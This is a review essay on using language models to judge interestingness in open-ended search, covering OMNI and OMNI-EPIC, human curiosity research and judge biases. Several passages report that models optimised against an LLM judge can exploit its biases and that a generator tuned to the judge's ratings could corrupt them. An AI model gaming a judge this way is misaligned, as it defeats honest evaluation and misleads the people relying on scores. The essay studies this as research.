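# Language models as judges of what is interesting: inherited human biases in open-ended AI systems

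## Background: open-ended search and the judge of interestingness

Open-ended search is a family of methods in artificial intelligence in which a program keeps producing new things, such as tasks for a robot, images or research ideas, without a fixed final goal. Most machine learning systems are evaluated by how close they come to a target. An open-ended system has no such target, so it needs another way to select which of its products to develop further. Researchers now often use a foundation model for this, meaning a large model trained on broad human-made data, such as a language model or a model that handles both text and images. They prompt it to judge whether people would find an item interesting. The model may have learned human quirks of attention along with human judgment, and the search uses its judgments repeatedly.

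*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) gives the most precise definition of open-endedness. An observer watches a sequence of artifacts and tries to predict later ones. The sequence is novel if, however much the observer has learned by a given moment, harder-to-predict artifacts are still to come. It is learnable if a longer history makes any given later artifact easier to predict. An open-ended system must produce a sequence that is both. A television showing random static isn't novel, because the observer soon learns all there is to learn about static. A television that keeps switching to unrelated kinds of static is novel but not learnable, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

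Under this definition, the interesting features of an artifact are the ones the observer chooses as worth predicting. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) likewise defines novelty relative to an observer, who may be a person or an algorithm. Both definitions therefore let the observer decide what is interesting.

### The search loop

A robot that has learned to lay a fork beside a plate in a simulated kitchen could next learn to lay it a centimetre further left, then at a slight angle, and so on without end. Each of these tasks is new and learnable, but hardly any is worth the training time. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses endlessly rearranged silverware to illustrate the problem that its system was meant to solve.

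Its successor runs a loop that serves well as a general template. As Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, describe it, the steps are roughly these:

1. Draw parents. The program picks a random task from the archive, the growing store of items from which the system builds new ones, and retrieves the tasks most similar to it. Some are tasks the robot learned and some are tasks it failed.
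2. Generate a variant. A language model reads the parents and proposes a next task that should be learnable and interesting. A further prompt turns the proposal into code for a simulated world and a reward.
3. Judge it. Another prompt sets the new task beside its nearest neighbours in the archive and asks whether it is interestingly new.
4. Keep or discard. If the answer is no, the program throws the task away and asks for another. If yes, it trains the robot, checks whether the robot succeeded, and files the task in the archive as learned or, after repeated attempts, as failed.

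A judge of interestingness acts in both step 2 and step 3. Step 3 is an explicit check, while in step 2 the instruction to propose something interesting filters out ideas before the model writes them down. Faldor and colleagues give two reasons for adding the explicit check: the generator cannot read the whole archive at once, and evaluating an idea is often easier for a model than coming up with a good one. Step 1 draws at random, but only from what earlier judgments let through, so any bias in the judge also affects what the next round builds on.

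The gate does not have to exclude boring tasks completely. In the original OMNI, the model sorted tasks from a fixed list into interesting and boring. The program then multiplied a boring task's chance of selection by 0.001, which has nearly the same effect as excluding it.

### Why formulas fell short

Before language models were good enough for this job, researchers wrote the judge as a formula. Novelty search, a method from the late 2000s onward, scores an item by its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours among past behaviours. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) gives it as

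ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where the μᵢ are those neighbours. Everything depends on how the designer measures distance. For a robot in a maze, the final position works nicely. For the fork, final position would reward exactly the endless shuffling that the designer wants to avoid. The trouble gets worse with scale: novelty search can do poorly when the space of behaviours is vast or includes dimensions unrelated to the task, according to *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014).

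Another approach rewards the agent for surprise, measured as the error of its own predictions. This fails with pure randomness, which the agent can never learn to predict, so the reward never runs out. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this by adding a television with random channels to a maze. A natural fix is to reward learning progress, the drop in error, instead of the error itself. Simple versions of this can still do worse than random movement. In a noisy environment in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), an agent rewarded for the one-step drop in error finished with a mean error of 2.94, against 2.35 for an agent moving at random. Better measures of progress can ignore random noise, but they still reward the robot with the fork, because it really does make progress on each new placement.

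Zhang, Lehman and colleagues attribute these failures to Goodhart's law, which Marilyn Strathern worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Distance between behaviours tracks novelty tolerably well until a program selects for distance and finds the easiest way to increase it. The law also applies to model judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that models optimised against such a judge may learn to exploit its biases instead of writing better answers. In an open-ended loop, this requires no strategy, because items that happen to have a feature the judge favours survive more often and become parents.

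### A model in place of a person

The argument for using a foundation model is that people constantly write about what they find interesting or dull, so a model trained on that writing should learn the distinction. Researchers can then prompt the model for that judgment without having to define "worthwhile". Hughes and colleagues repeat the claim that foundation models capture human notions of interestingness, and cite the OMNI work for it. The argument is plausible, but researchers still need to check the model's choices against people's.

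Gangloff (2026) ran such a check in mathematics in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, including a test close to the fork problem. A language model wrote dull variants, such as special cases or weaker versions, of each of 1,467 results that mathematicians had singled out. Without the most trivial variants, the model judge ranked the real result first in 45% of groups, compared with 26% for a random pick. Gangloff's judges were open models from 2024, far behind the current best, so the 45% figure is better evidence that the task is hard than of a limit on what models can achieve.

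A model judge is any language or vision-language model that scores or compares items in place of a person. It can judge pointwise, giving one item a score or a label, or pairwise, choosing the better of two items. The novelty check in *rTaste* (2026), a test of research agents' judgment, is pointwise. The model reads a paper and a proposed follow-up experiment, searches earlier work, and answers "equivalent", "close variant", "distinct" or "unknown". It is instructed not to consider whether the experiment is valuable. OMNI-EPIC's judge must give a single verdict on novelty, surprise and worth together, which makes it harder to tell afterwards which of the three it misjudged.

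Language models are more easily swayed by style when they compare two answers (pairwise) than when they score each one separately (pointwise). Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, rewrote the losing answer in each pair to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked four open models to judge again. Pairwise verdicts flipped in about 35% of cases and pointwise ones in about 9%. On separate answers matched for quality, the pointwise judges gave equal scores to between 85% and 93% of pairs, while the pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, which leaves room for style to decide between equally good answers.

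However, the pointwise judge may be steadier partly because a score given in isolation can miss small but real differences. Earlier work surveyed in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that pairwise verdicts agree better with human ones, and that people, like model judges, rely more on surface traits when they compare items. It also found that pointwise scoring is easier to fool with text written to do so. Pointwise judging has the further advantage of needing fewer judgments, since scoring an archive of 1,000 items takes 1,000 calls, while comparing every pair takes 499,500 comparisons.

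### When a lean counts as a bias

Suppose the kitchen judge keeps choosing tasks that involve fire. We can call this preference a bias, rather than just a taste, only if the judge's verdicts depart systematically from some reference standard.

Gangloff measures this distinction by fitting weights to the choices of several groups who single out theorems in a large formal library, such as the contributors who mark a file's main results and the curators of famous-theorem lists. The average of those weights is the shared part of interestingness, and he calls each group's deviation from it taste. The shared weights alone kept 91% to 99% of the predictive power of each group's own weights. Curated lists gave extra credit to theorems that rest on a long chain of earlier results, a preference that it would be odd to call a bias.

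A judge's bias can be measured against at least three references. The first is the judge's own considered view. If swapping the order of two items changes the verdict, the judge's verdicts are inconsistent, and no outside standard is needed to show it. The second is expert consensus, and the third is later usefulness. These last two can disagree. In Gangloff's sample of papers, results were scored using the authors' own choices, namely which results they stated in the introduction and what kind of result each was. This score ranked a result that later papers cited above an uncited one in only 62.5% of pairs, where chance gives 50%. A judge could therefore look biased when measured against one of these two references and sound when measured against the other. The most important bias in open-ended search is attention bias, which means favouring a feature that draws interest without making the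 item more valuable. Whether an item counts as more valuable always depends on which reference is used.

### Three sources of error

A judge shares some of its errors with the people who wrote its training data. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied which stage of training introduces such errors. They took two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained each on the other's fine-tuning data, the smaller set of example instructions and answers that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They measured 32 cognitive biases by comparing answers to a neutral prompt with answers to a prompt containing a lure, such as a suggestive number ahead of an estimate. The bias patterns grouped more by original model than by fine-tuning data. This suggests that the biases come from pretraining, the first long pass over raw text, but the two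 models also differ in architecture, so the result does not quite prove that human writing is the cause. Anchoring on a number is also quite different from finding a task interesting, so the result may not carry over to judgments of interestingness.

Later training still affects these biases. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) found stronger biases in models after instruction tuning. Even in the 2025 experiments, the original fine-tuning raised T5's tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable from −0.03 to 0.50, on a scale from −1 to 1, and lowered OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32. The two findings are compatible if pretraining establishes the pattern and later training strengthens or weakens parts of it.

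The second source is training on human preferences, in which raters score or compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards what they liked. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, suspected that raters favour familiar-sounding text, and wrote the rating as

r = r_true + α log π_ref + noise,

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and π_ref is the probability that a raw pretrained model gives it, a stand-in for how typical it is. On 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings, they estimated α at 0.57 with one raw model and 0.65 with another. Zero would mean no lean. They then derived what training does with it. Among equally useful answers, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to the raw model's raised to the power 1 + α/β, where β sets how tightly training holds the model to its starting point. If α and β happen to be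 equal, an answer that was twice as likely as its rival becomes four times as likely.

This concerns what a model writes. Whether the same model also judges typical items more favorably is a separate question. If it does, that preference works directly against the goal of an open-ended system. Not every kind of fine-tuning narrows a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on example answers can leave a model's output either too varied or too uniform, depending on the model and the data.

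Preference training can also make a model a less accurate stand-in for people. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, used only human-written answers and human votes. Giving popular answers more weight in training made the model worse at predicting the answers that other people write, as did favouring unpopular answers or shuffling the weights at random. The model did get better at predicting votes, however. Judging interestingness is closer to voting than to writing, so the trade-off may be acceptable for a judge, but developers cannot assume that a model whose answers people like will also answer as people do.

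The third source is biases peculiar to models. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) lists position bias (preferring an item because of its place in the order), verbosity bias (preferring longer text more than its content warrants) and self-preference (favouring output from the judge's own model family more than its quality warrants). These biases can be hard to separate from those of the second source. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined the human ratings behind several reward models, which are trained to score answers as raters would. When only one of two answers used jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. A slight human preference like this can become a strong bias in the model, which then appears to have originated there.

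### Amplify, preserve, dilute

To tell whether a judge exaggerates a human bias, we need to measure the judge and people on the same items. Bharadwaj and colleagues offer a workable method. They had a language model rewrite an answer to add one feature, such as flattery, then rewrite it again without the feature, so that both versions would show any side effects of rewriting. People and models then chose between the two. The skew is the share of pairs in which the version with the feature was chosen, and 50% means no preference.

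A judge *amplifies* a human bias if its skew is further from 50% than the human skew in the same direction, *preserves* it if the two match, and *dilutes* it if its own skew is smaller. In the flattery test, language models acting as evaluators chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, and people about 50%. This counts as amplification under the definition, but people had almost no skew to amplify, so "added" might be more accurate. The reward models came close to the human figure and so preserved it. They still disagreed with the human majority on a substantial share of individual pairs, which is possible because two judges can choose flattery equally often but on different pairs.

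## What draws human interest, and when it misleads

Psychologists have studied interest and curiosity since the mid-twentieth century and have found that interest does not simply rise with novelty.

### Novelty that people can cope with

Most later work on interest starts from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who explained it by what he called collative variables, such as novelty, complexity and incongruity. He called them collative because a person has to collate, or compare, what is in front of them with something else, usually what they already know, to notice that it is new or that its parts don't fit together. A picture is therefore novel only relative to a particular observer, which is also why the definitions of open-endedness need one. Later researchers added an upper limit. In 1982, Day described a zone of curiosity between boredom, where there is too little uncertainty, and anxiety,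 where there is too much.

Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, treated curiosity as a form of deprivation in which a person notices a gap in their knowledge and wants to close it. He meant this to explain features that earlier theories had neglected: curiosity is intense, passes quickly, goes with impulsiveness and tends to disappoint once satisfied. If answers tend to disappoint, the strength of someone's curiosity is an unreliable guide to the answer's value. Even so, *The demand for and avoidance of information* cites several experiments in which participants made real sacrifices to learn things that had no practical use for them.

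The size of the gap in a person's knowledge also matters. In a 2009 study, Kang and colleagues asked people trivia questions and found them most curious when their confidence in the answer was between 0.45 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. People who had no idea or felt certain were less curious.

Paul Silvia's *What Is Interesting?* (2005) may explain why. On his account, interest depends on two appraisals, or quick judgments of one's situation. The person must find the thing new or complex and must also feel able to understand it. A dense proof can therefore fascinate a mathematician and bore someone who can't follow it, even if it is equally new to both. Silvia let participants look at images for as long as they liked and treated viewing time as a sign of interest. Improbable Research's *He’s Interested in Interesting-ness* (2010) highlights one of his less intuitive conclusions, that pleasantness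 is probably not central to interest. Developers who train models on answers that raters like may therefore not be teaching them what raters find interesting.

Silvia mostly studied how people react to things they see. Scherer and Fontaine examined what people mean by the word "interest". Like Silvia, they found that interest involves feeling able to cope, but they also found that it involves relevance to one's goals and the violation of norms. This difference could matter for a language model, since the prompt gives it only the word.

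### Interesting whether or not it is true

In *That's Interesting!*, the sociologist Murray Davis (1971) argued that a theory attracts attention by denying something its audience takes for granted, and that its truth has very little to do with how much attention it gets. He collected well-known social theories and found that he could restate all of them as "What seems to be X is in reality non-X". For example, Émile Durkheim presented suicide, which seems to be an individual act, as a product of society, and Sigmund Freud held that love and hate, which seem incompatible, coexist. Davis sorted such reversals into twelve categories, most of which work in both directions, so a theorist can find order in apparent chaos or chaos in apparent order.

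A claim can also fail to interest people in three ways. They call it obvious if it confirms what they already believe, irrelevant if it touches none of their beliefs, and absurd if it contradicts all of them. Davis thought that a claim becomes more interesting the more firmly its audience holds the belief it attacks, up to the point where they start to doubt the author's sanity. His rule was therefore that an interesting claim denies "weakly held assumptions". Interest rises and then falls here, as it does with trivia questions.

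Under the rule, what is interesting depends on the audience. Experts often form a field by rejecting what laypeople believe, so a claim that overturns the experts' view may just return to the lay view, which makes it exciting to experts but obvious to laypeople. A prompt for what "humans" would find interesting doesn't specify which group the model should imitate.

Davis measured none of this. He chose theories that were already widely known and did not compare them with forgotten ones, which may have denied just as many assumptions. He called his purpose heuristic and suggested that a more rigorous study might survey sociologists about their favourite propositions. His essay also uses the technique it describes, since it opens by denying that great theorists are great because their theories are true. His account is best read as a hypothesis, but a worrying one for anyone building a judge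 of ideas, because a program can keep reversing common beliefs without any of the results being true. Davis did find a limit to the technique when he tried to complete his index mechanically by adding the logical opposite of each new category. He could not find a convincing example and gave up.

### Negative words and missing information in headlines

The largest experimental evidence on attention comes from Upworthy, a website famous for clickbait. Between January 2013 and April 2015, the site showed visitors different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these trials, covering 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. They registered their predictions before they received the main data. They counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary and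 adjusted for the headline's length, complexity and date.

In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to an average click rate of 1.39%, so one more negative word brought roughly three extra clicks per 10,000 views. The effect is small, but it appeared with three different word lists, and on a site that advertised itself as a source of positive news.

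Length and moral language had larger effects than negative words. A one-standard-deviation increase in length raised the odds of a click by about 4%, against 1.5% for the same increase in the share of negative words. Moral language lowered the odds by about 2.4%. Sad words increased clicks, but words expressing fear reduced them, contrary to the prediction, and the test for anger was inconclusive. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may matter more when people share a story in public than when they choose privately what to read. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) extends the general finding about negativity from clicks to sharing.

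There are two reasons for caution. The site assigned headlines to readers at random, but its editors chose the words, so a headline with "awful" in it may differ from its rivals in other ways too. The random assignment was also faulty for part of the period, and Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024), in *Author Correction*, reported that the fault may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22% of the archive, between June 2013 and January 2014. The likely cause, according to Matias (2024), was a cache, which stores copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic. It probably served everybody one version until that copy expired, then switched to the next. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without the suspect tests and got nearly identical results. So did Gligorić and colleagues, whose *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (2023) had also found that negative emotion words and length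 go with success. Both teams used the same archive, so their agreement shows that the result holds under a different analysis, but not that it would hold on another site.

Upworthy also specialised in headlines that withhold something. In one early success, its founders changed a video's caption from "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" to "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is ...", and the video drew 17 million views. Publishers call this a curiosity gap, after theories like Loewenstein's. Yet in nine earlier results comparing such headlines with plain summaries, the curiosity-gap headlines did better in two, the summaries did better in three, and four showed no clear difference.

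In *When curiosity gaps backfire*, Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025) suspected that earlier studies conflicted because they treated the curiosity gap as either present or absent. They scored headlines for concreteness, or how easily a reader can picture what the words refer to, on a scale where "tomato" gets 5 and "idea" gets 1.62, and compared headlines within 8,977 experiments. When all the headlines in a test were very vague, a more concrete one had a higher predicted click rate (0.91% against 0.86%). When all were very concrete, a vaguer one did better (1.17% against 1.06%). Half of the tests were in the range where more concreteness significantly lowered the click rate, and only 8.7% were in the range where it raised it. However, readers of a clickbait site may be unusually fond of vagueness. The information-gap theory predicts this pattern, although nobody measured what the readers knew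 or how curious they felt.

### Explanations that seem deeper than they are

People may also favour an explanation because it sounds scientific. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) asked people to rate explanations of 18 psychological findings. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to overestimate how many other people know a fact that you know. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another point of view. The bad one, that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, only restated the result. Some participants read versions that also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe, though these details added nothing to the logic.

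Novices, students of cognitive neuroscience and experts all rated good explanations above bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among the 81 novices and 22 students, but not among the 48 experts. The experts rated good explanations lower when they contained the irrelevant neuroscience.

The groups were small, so the replications matter. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, ran a preregistered online study with 430 people, from some without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mostly among the less expert. Going by the fitted coefficients, adding the irrelevant sentence improved the rating from someone with only a high school diploma about as much as replacing a bad explanation with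 a good one. The effect disappeared somewhere between a science degree and a doctorate in neuroscience, and beyond that point the sentence lowered ratings. However, expertise did not make people significantly better at telling good explanations from bad. People can apparently learn to distrust jargon without getting better at judging substance, and the same might be true of a language model.

The effect also varies from one text to another. In the online study, ratings differed about as much between the 18 findings as between good and bad explanations. Väth and colleagues had also used the "curse of knowledge" item with 887 students over years of a lecture course. Among those students, adding neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28, on a scale from −2 to 2, and barely changed that of the bad one. That pattern became clear only after about 400 students,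 so testing a model judge on a handful of items could easily give the wrong answer.

Bennett and McLaughlin pooled 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants and found that including neuroscience had a small, highly significant effect that varied a good deal across studies. The effect was stronger when the same person saw material with and without neuroscience, which resembles the finding that style sways language models more easily in pairwise judging. It was also stronger when people rated their own satisfaction than when they judged how convincing an argument was.

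An early experiment suggested that brain pictures make a text more credible, but Michael, Newman and colleagues repeated it in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero (*On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, 2013).

Some of the appeal of added neuroscience could come from length. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2015), Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins found that longer explanations satisfied people more, but that paper and at least two others from 2014 and 2015 found that length alone does not account for the appeal. A likelier cause is a general preference for reductive detail, meaning detail from a more basic science, since people show the same preference in several other disciplines. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (2018) reports that people also prefer explanations that name more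 causes, and even explanations that only give the phenomenon an empty label.

### When the pull is a useful guide

These preferences may be sensible shortcuts. The easiest to defend is curiosity, which peaks when people are moderately confident of an answer. A little more information would settle a lot about a question someone can half answer, so this peak directs attention to what the person can learn next. An open-ended system needs much the same from its judge. The case for surprise is more ambiguous. A claim that contradicts our beliefs would teach us more than one that confirms them if it were true, but given what we already believe, it is also less likely to be true. Our interest in a surprising claim is therefore a good reason to check it but not to accept it.

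When Upworthy tested different headlines for the same story, negative wording won extra clicks without making the story any more useful. The usual defence of people's interest in negative news is that knowing about a danger lets them plan for it or avoid it. That is plausible for a flood warning, but it doesn't explain the Upworthy clicks well. If it did, we would also expect fearful words to attract readers, but they put readers off.

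Signs of scientific depth are useful when they are hard to fake. Most readers can't check an explanation in an unfamiliar field, so they rely on signs such as a mention of brain scans, which often means that someone did scan brains. These signs mislead when a writer can add them without doing the research, as the experimenters did and as any language model can. Length is also unreliable, because a writer can easily pad an explanation.

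### Features to test in a model judge

Language models reproduce at least some human biases about content, so each feature below is worth testing. A tester can add most of them to an item without changing its substance. Surprise and familiarity are harder to add this way because they depend on what the audience already knows.

- Surprise: the human evidence is strong that moderate novelty or uncertainty attracts people and that they lose interest when they can't make sense of something. It is weak for Davis's more specific claim about denying weakly held beliefs.
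- Negativity: strong for clicks on headlines, though the effect is small and nearly all of the experimental evidence here comes from one website. For fear and anger in particular it is weak.
- Vividness: weak. Brain images added almost nothing, and concrete wording helped some headlines and hurt others.
- Apparent depth: strong for irrelevant neuroscience in text, among people without training in the field. The average effect is mild and depends heavily on the item.
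- Familiarity: weak. *Verbalized Sampling* found that raters lean towards typical text, but they were judging which answer was better, not which was more interesting.
- Length: strong, both for headlines and for explanations. The headlines averaged only 15 words, however, so the result may not extend to a judge comparing two research proposals of several pages.

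## OMNI, OMNI-EPIC and later systems: what their own experiments show

The researchers who built the first model judges of interestingness tested whether an agent learns more when a language model picks interesting tasks for it, and it usually does. They did not add features such as negativity or length to a task to see how the judge reacted. Better learning also doesn't show that the model picks what people would pick, even though OMNI stands for Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness.

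### How OMNI weighs a task

OMNI trains an agent by trial and error and keeps adjusting how often the agent practises each task. In Zhang and colleagues' version for a fixed list of tasks, the chance of picking a task depends on its learning-progress weight multiplied by its interest weight.

To get the learning-progress weight, the program regularly measures how often the agent succeeds at the task and corrects for the success rate of random actions. It smooths the result into a recent average, p_recent, and smooths that again into a slower one, p_gradual. Progress is the gap between them after a rescaling:

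LP = |f(p_recent) − f(p_gradual)|, where f(p) = 0.9p / (0.1 + 0.8p).

The rescaling magnifies differences between low success rates. An improvement from 10% to 20% counts as 0.19, but an improvement from 80% to 90% counts as only 0.015, so the agent spends more time on tasks it is just beginning to manage. Because the formula takes the absolute difference, a task also gains weight when the agent starts to forget it.

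The interest weight is 1 for an interesting task and 0.001 for a boring one. The program starts with the task that the agent does best and labels it interesting without consulting the language model. It then tells the model that the agent can do this task well and asks which of the remaining tasks are interesting. The model receives only the names of the tasks, with no view of the game. Tasks that it rejects go into the boring set. The program adds the task that the agent does best among the rest to the interesting set, then asks again until every task is sorted. In Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, "collect wood" might enter the interesting set first. The model would then reject "collect 2 wood" through "collect 10 wood", and "place table" might enter next.

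OMNI used GPT-3 as the judge for Crafter. The prompt describes a player who wants to learn as many different skills as possible and includes three worked examples. In the first, the player can already collect wood. The sample answers mark collecting one, two or three pieces of wood as uninteresting, and unrelated tasks such as making a stone sword as interesting. The prompt doesn't mention what humans find interesting, and neither do the GPT-4 prompts for OMNI's other two environments. Because the worked examples label repeats of a mastered skill as boring, GPT-3 could have sorted the Crafter tasks correctly just by copying the pattern.

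### What the agents learned

Zhang and colleagues took the 15 Crafter tasks that are unrelated to survival and labeled them interesting. They added 90 boring tasks, all numerical repeats like those above, and 1,023 extremely hard ones, which they set up so that the agent always failed. The table gives medians over ten training runs. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

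| How the program chose tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| By learning progress alone | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| By learning progress and interest (OMNI) | 82 | 14 | 78% |

OMNI's agents also learned more of the boring tasks, roughly 68 compared with 46, although they hardly ever practised them. An agent that can collect one diamond presumably has most of the skill it needs to collect three. Filtering out tasks therefore does little harm in Crafter, since the agent can learn most of what the judge rejects by practising something else. Rejecting a task would do more harm if no other task taught the same skill.

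OMNI also did better in BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 possible sequences of instructions. Its agents learned 8 tasks there, against 4 with learning progress alone and 1 with random choice. In AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, GPT-4 proposed the tasks, and the agents learned 13, against 2 and 0 for the alternatives. But the alternatives had to choose from random combinations of actions, such as breaking an egg, putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread, and most of these combinations were too hard. OMNI's advantage in AI2-THOR may have come mainly from GPT-4 proposing tasks that the agents could do, whether or not they were interesting.

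### The near-tie with the oracle

To test the language model as a judge, Zhang and colleagues compared it with an "oracle", a fixed rule that gives full weight to the tasks they had designated as interesting and a weight of 0.001 to all others. In the main Crafter and BabyAI experiments, agents guided by the language model did about as well as agents guided by the oracle. The two differed significantly in only one of the statistical comparisons.

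The model's choices were as useful as the researchers' own rule, but this is weaker evidence that the choices match what people find interesting, because the researchers wrote the rule without surveying anyone. In BabyAI, the rule counted single-instruction tasks as interesting because the agents never mastered even those. That is sensible, but it reflects the agents' ability more than human taste.

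Zhang and colleagues also tested a much simpler judge in Crafter. They replaced the language model with an embedding model, which turns each task's name into a list of numbers so that similar names get similar numbers. A program then grouped the names and treated every task in an already explored group as boring. This worked as well as GPT-3 in the main test, where the only boring tasks were repeats. The language model did better once the researchers added compounds, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe", as further boring tasks. With compounds included, agents learned 96 tasks under OMNI, 67 under learning progress alone and 101 under the oracle. Recognising that a compound teaches little to an agent that can already do both parts takes some reasoning about the learner, so this result is better evidence of the language model's judgement than the main one.

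GPT-3 did worst at judging synonymous tasks. Zhang and colleagues added tasks such as "gather wood", which has the same success condition as "collect wood", and GPT-3 marked them as boring. Most people would do the same, but the agent received each task as a set of words and had no prior knowledge of English, so it had to learn "gather wood" from scratch. The oracle therefore counted synonyms of interesting tasks as interesting. Over all tasks, OMNI's agents learned 307, compared with 302 under learning progress alone and 389 with the oracle. When the researchers added a note to the prompt that the agent had no prior knowledge of language, the total rose to 393.

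Here the judge misdirected the search by judging as a person would. The prompt was easy to fix, but the researchers found the fault by comparing the judge with an oracle, and they acknowledge that nobody will be able to write an oracle for every complex domain. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) raises the general objection that what helps a person learn need not help an artificial learner, so a judge could imitate people exactly and still choose badly. A judge might be able to correct some errors of this kind from the agent's results. In early trials, GPT-3 and GPT-4 changed their judgments about synonyms after analysing the agent's success rates.

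Repeats, compounds and synonyms all make a task redundant or make it seem redundant. None of the tests compared a vivid or impressive-sounding task with a plain one of equal value, so the judge could have had a strong attention bias without it affecting any of these results.

### OMNI-EPIC adds a second judge

Task names like "collect 2 wood" leave little room for such features, but OMNI-EPIC's tasks leave much more because each one is a full description with code. Faldor and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus to generate tasks for a small wheeled robot modelled on R2D2 from *Star Wars*. The generator reads up to five related tasks from the archive that the robot has learned and five that it has failed. GPT-4o, the second judge, reads the new task's description and code alongside those of ten neighbours, but it does not see the task being played.

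In OMNI-EPIC, GPT-4o may call a task interesting if it meets any one of five conditions: the task is novel, creative or surprising, fun or engaging to watch, suitably challenging, or useful according to humans. A task can therefore enter the archive just because it would be fun to watch. The robot learns nothing extra from a task being fun to watch, so for training the robot, this condition is an attention bias in the judge's instructions. Faldor and colleagues also present the system as a way to generate video games, where fun is the goal.

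One generated task is to knock over a tower of ten blocks. Its description gives the blocks different colours to make the environment "visually rich". The colours might be decoration, or they might be useful, since a robot trained with one set of colours may fail when the colours change. None of the experiments isolates the effect of such details on how GPT-4o judges a task.

The second judge seems to have rejected very few tasks. In the training run the paper shows in most detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and GPT-4o rejected only 1 as uninteresting. Either the generator already proposed good tasks or the judge was too lenient. To find out which, people would have to label the same tasks as interesting or not.

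### Cell coverage and ANNECS-OMNI

Faldor and colleagues measured the variety of tasks by cell coverage. They used an embedding model to convert each task's description and code into numbers, reduced these to a position on a two-dimensional map, and divided the map into a 50-by-50 grid. The score is the number of cells that contain at least one task. To generate more tasks for the main comparison, they skipped the robot's training and assumed it would succeed at every task.

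OMNI-EPIC covered significantly more squares than a version with no archive. It also beat a version that had neither the request for interesting tasks in the generator's prompt nor the second judge. Each version had only three runs, and in shorter runs with real training the differences were not always significant. Since the last version removed both uses of the judge, the comparison can't show which of them added the variety. If GPT-4o rejected as little here as in the training run, the generator's prompt probably accounted for most of it. Coverage also doesn't measure interest, because a stream of unrelated and pointless tasks would fill plenty of squares.

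To measure progress over time, Faldor and colleagues adapted an older measure called ANNECS (accumulated number of novel environments created and solved), which counts environments that are neither too easy nor too hard when created and that the system eventually solves. Their version, ANNECS-OMNI, also requires a foundation model to judge each new task interesting compared with those already solved. Over five runs of each version of the system, OMNI-EPIC scored significantly higher than both controls, and its count kept rising for as long as the researchers could afford to run it.

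The added condition is circular. A system that uses one model to select interesting tasks has an advantage on a measure that uses another model to judge whether tasks are interesting, and if the two models share a bias, tasks that fit it will raise the score. OMNI-EPIC also beat the controls on the original ANNECS, so its lead doesn't depend on the added condition. Its scores on the two measures were identical because every task its robots learned was also judged interesting. ANNECS-OMNI therefore added no information about OMNI-EPIC itself, and it isn't independent evidence that the tasks would interest people.

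Faldor and colleagues ran one study with people, in which fifty participants watched videos of the robot attempting its tasks and judged whether it had succeeded. Their judgments matched those of the automatic success detector 72.7% of the time. This figure does not measure how well the interestingness judge agrees with people.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers removed every mention of learnability from the generator's prompt and asked only for interesting and novel tasks. The robot learned none of the resulting tasks, compared with 16 in the main run. This was a single run, and the new prompt also called for rich environments with many different objects, which would have made the tasks harder. Still, requiring that tasks be learnable probably does a lot to keep the generator from producing tasks that are merely spectacular. Systems that judge research ideas or images often have no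 such test.

### Goodhart's law and the proposed remedy

Zhang and colleagues applied Goodhart's law to their own judge as well as to the formulas it replaced. They expected any model of interestingness to show pathologies once a system optimised against it. Their example is a task generator fine-tuned to produce whatever the judge rates as interesting, until the ratings are no longer a good guide to which tasks are interesting. OMNI did not fine-tune its generator this way, so its good results don't show how reliable the judge would be under that kind of optimisation.

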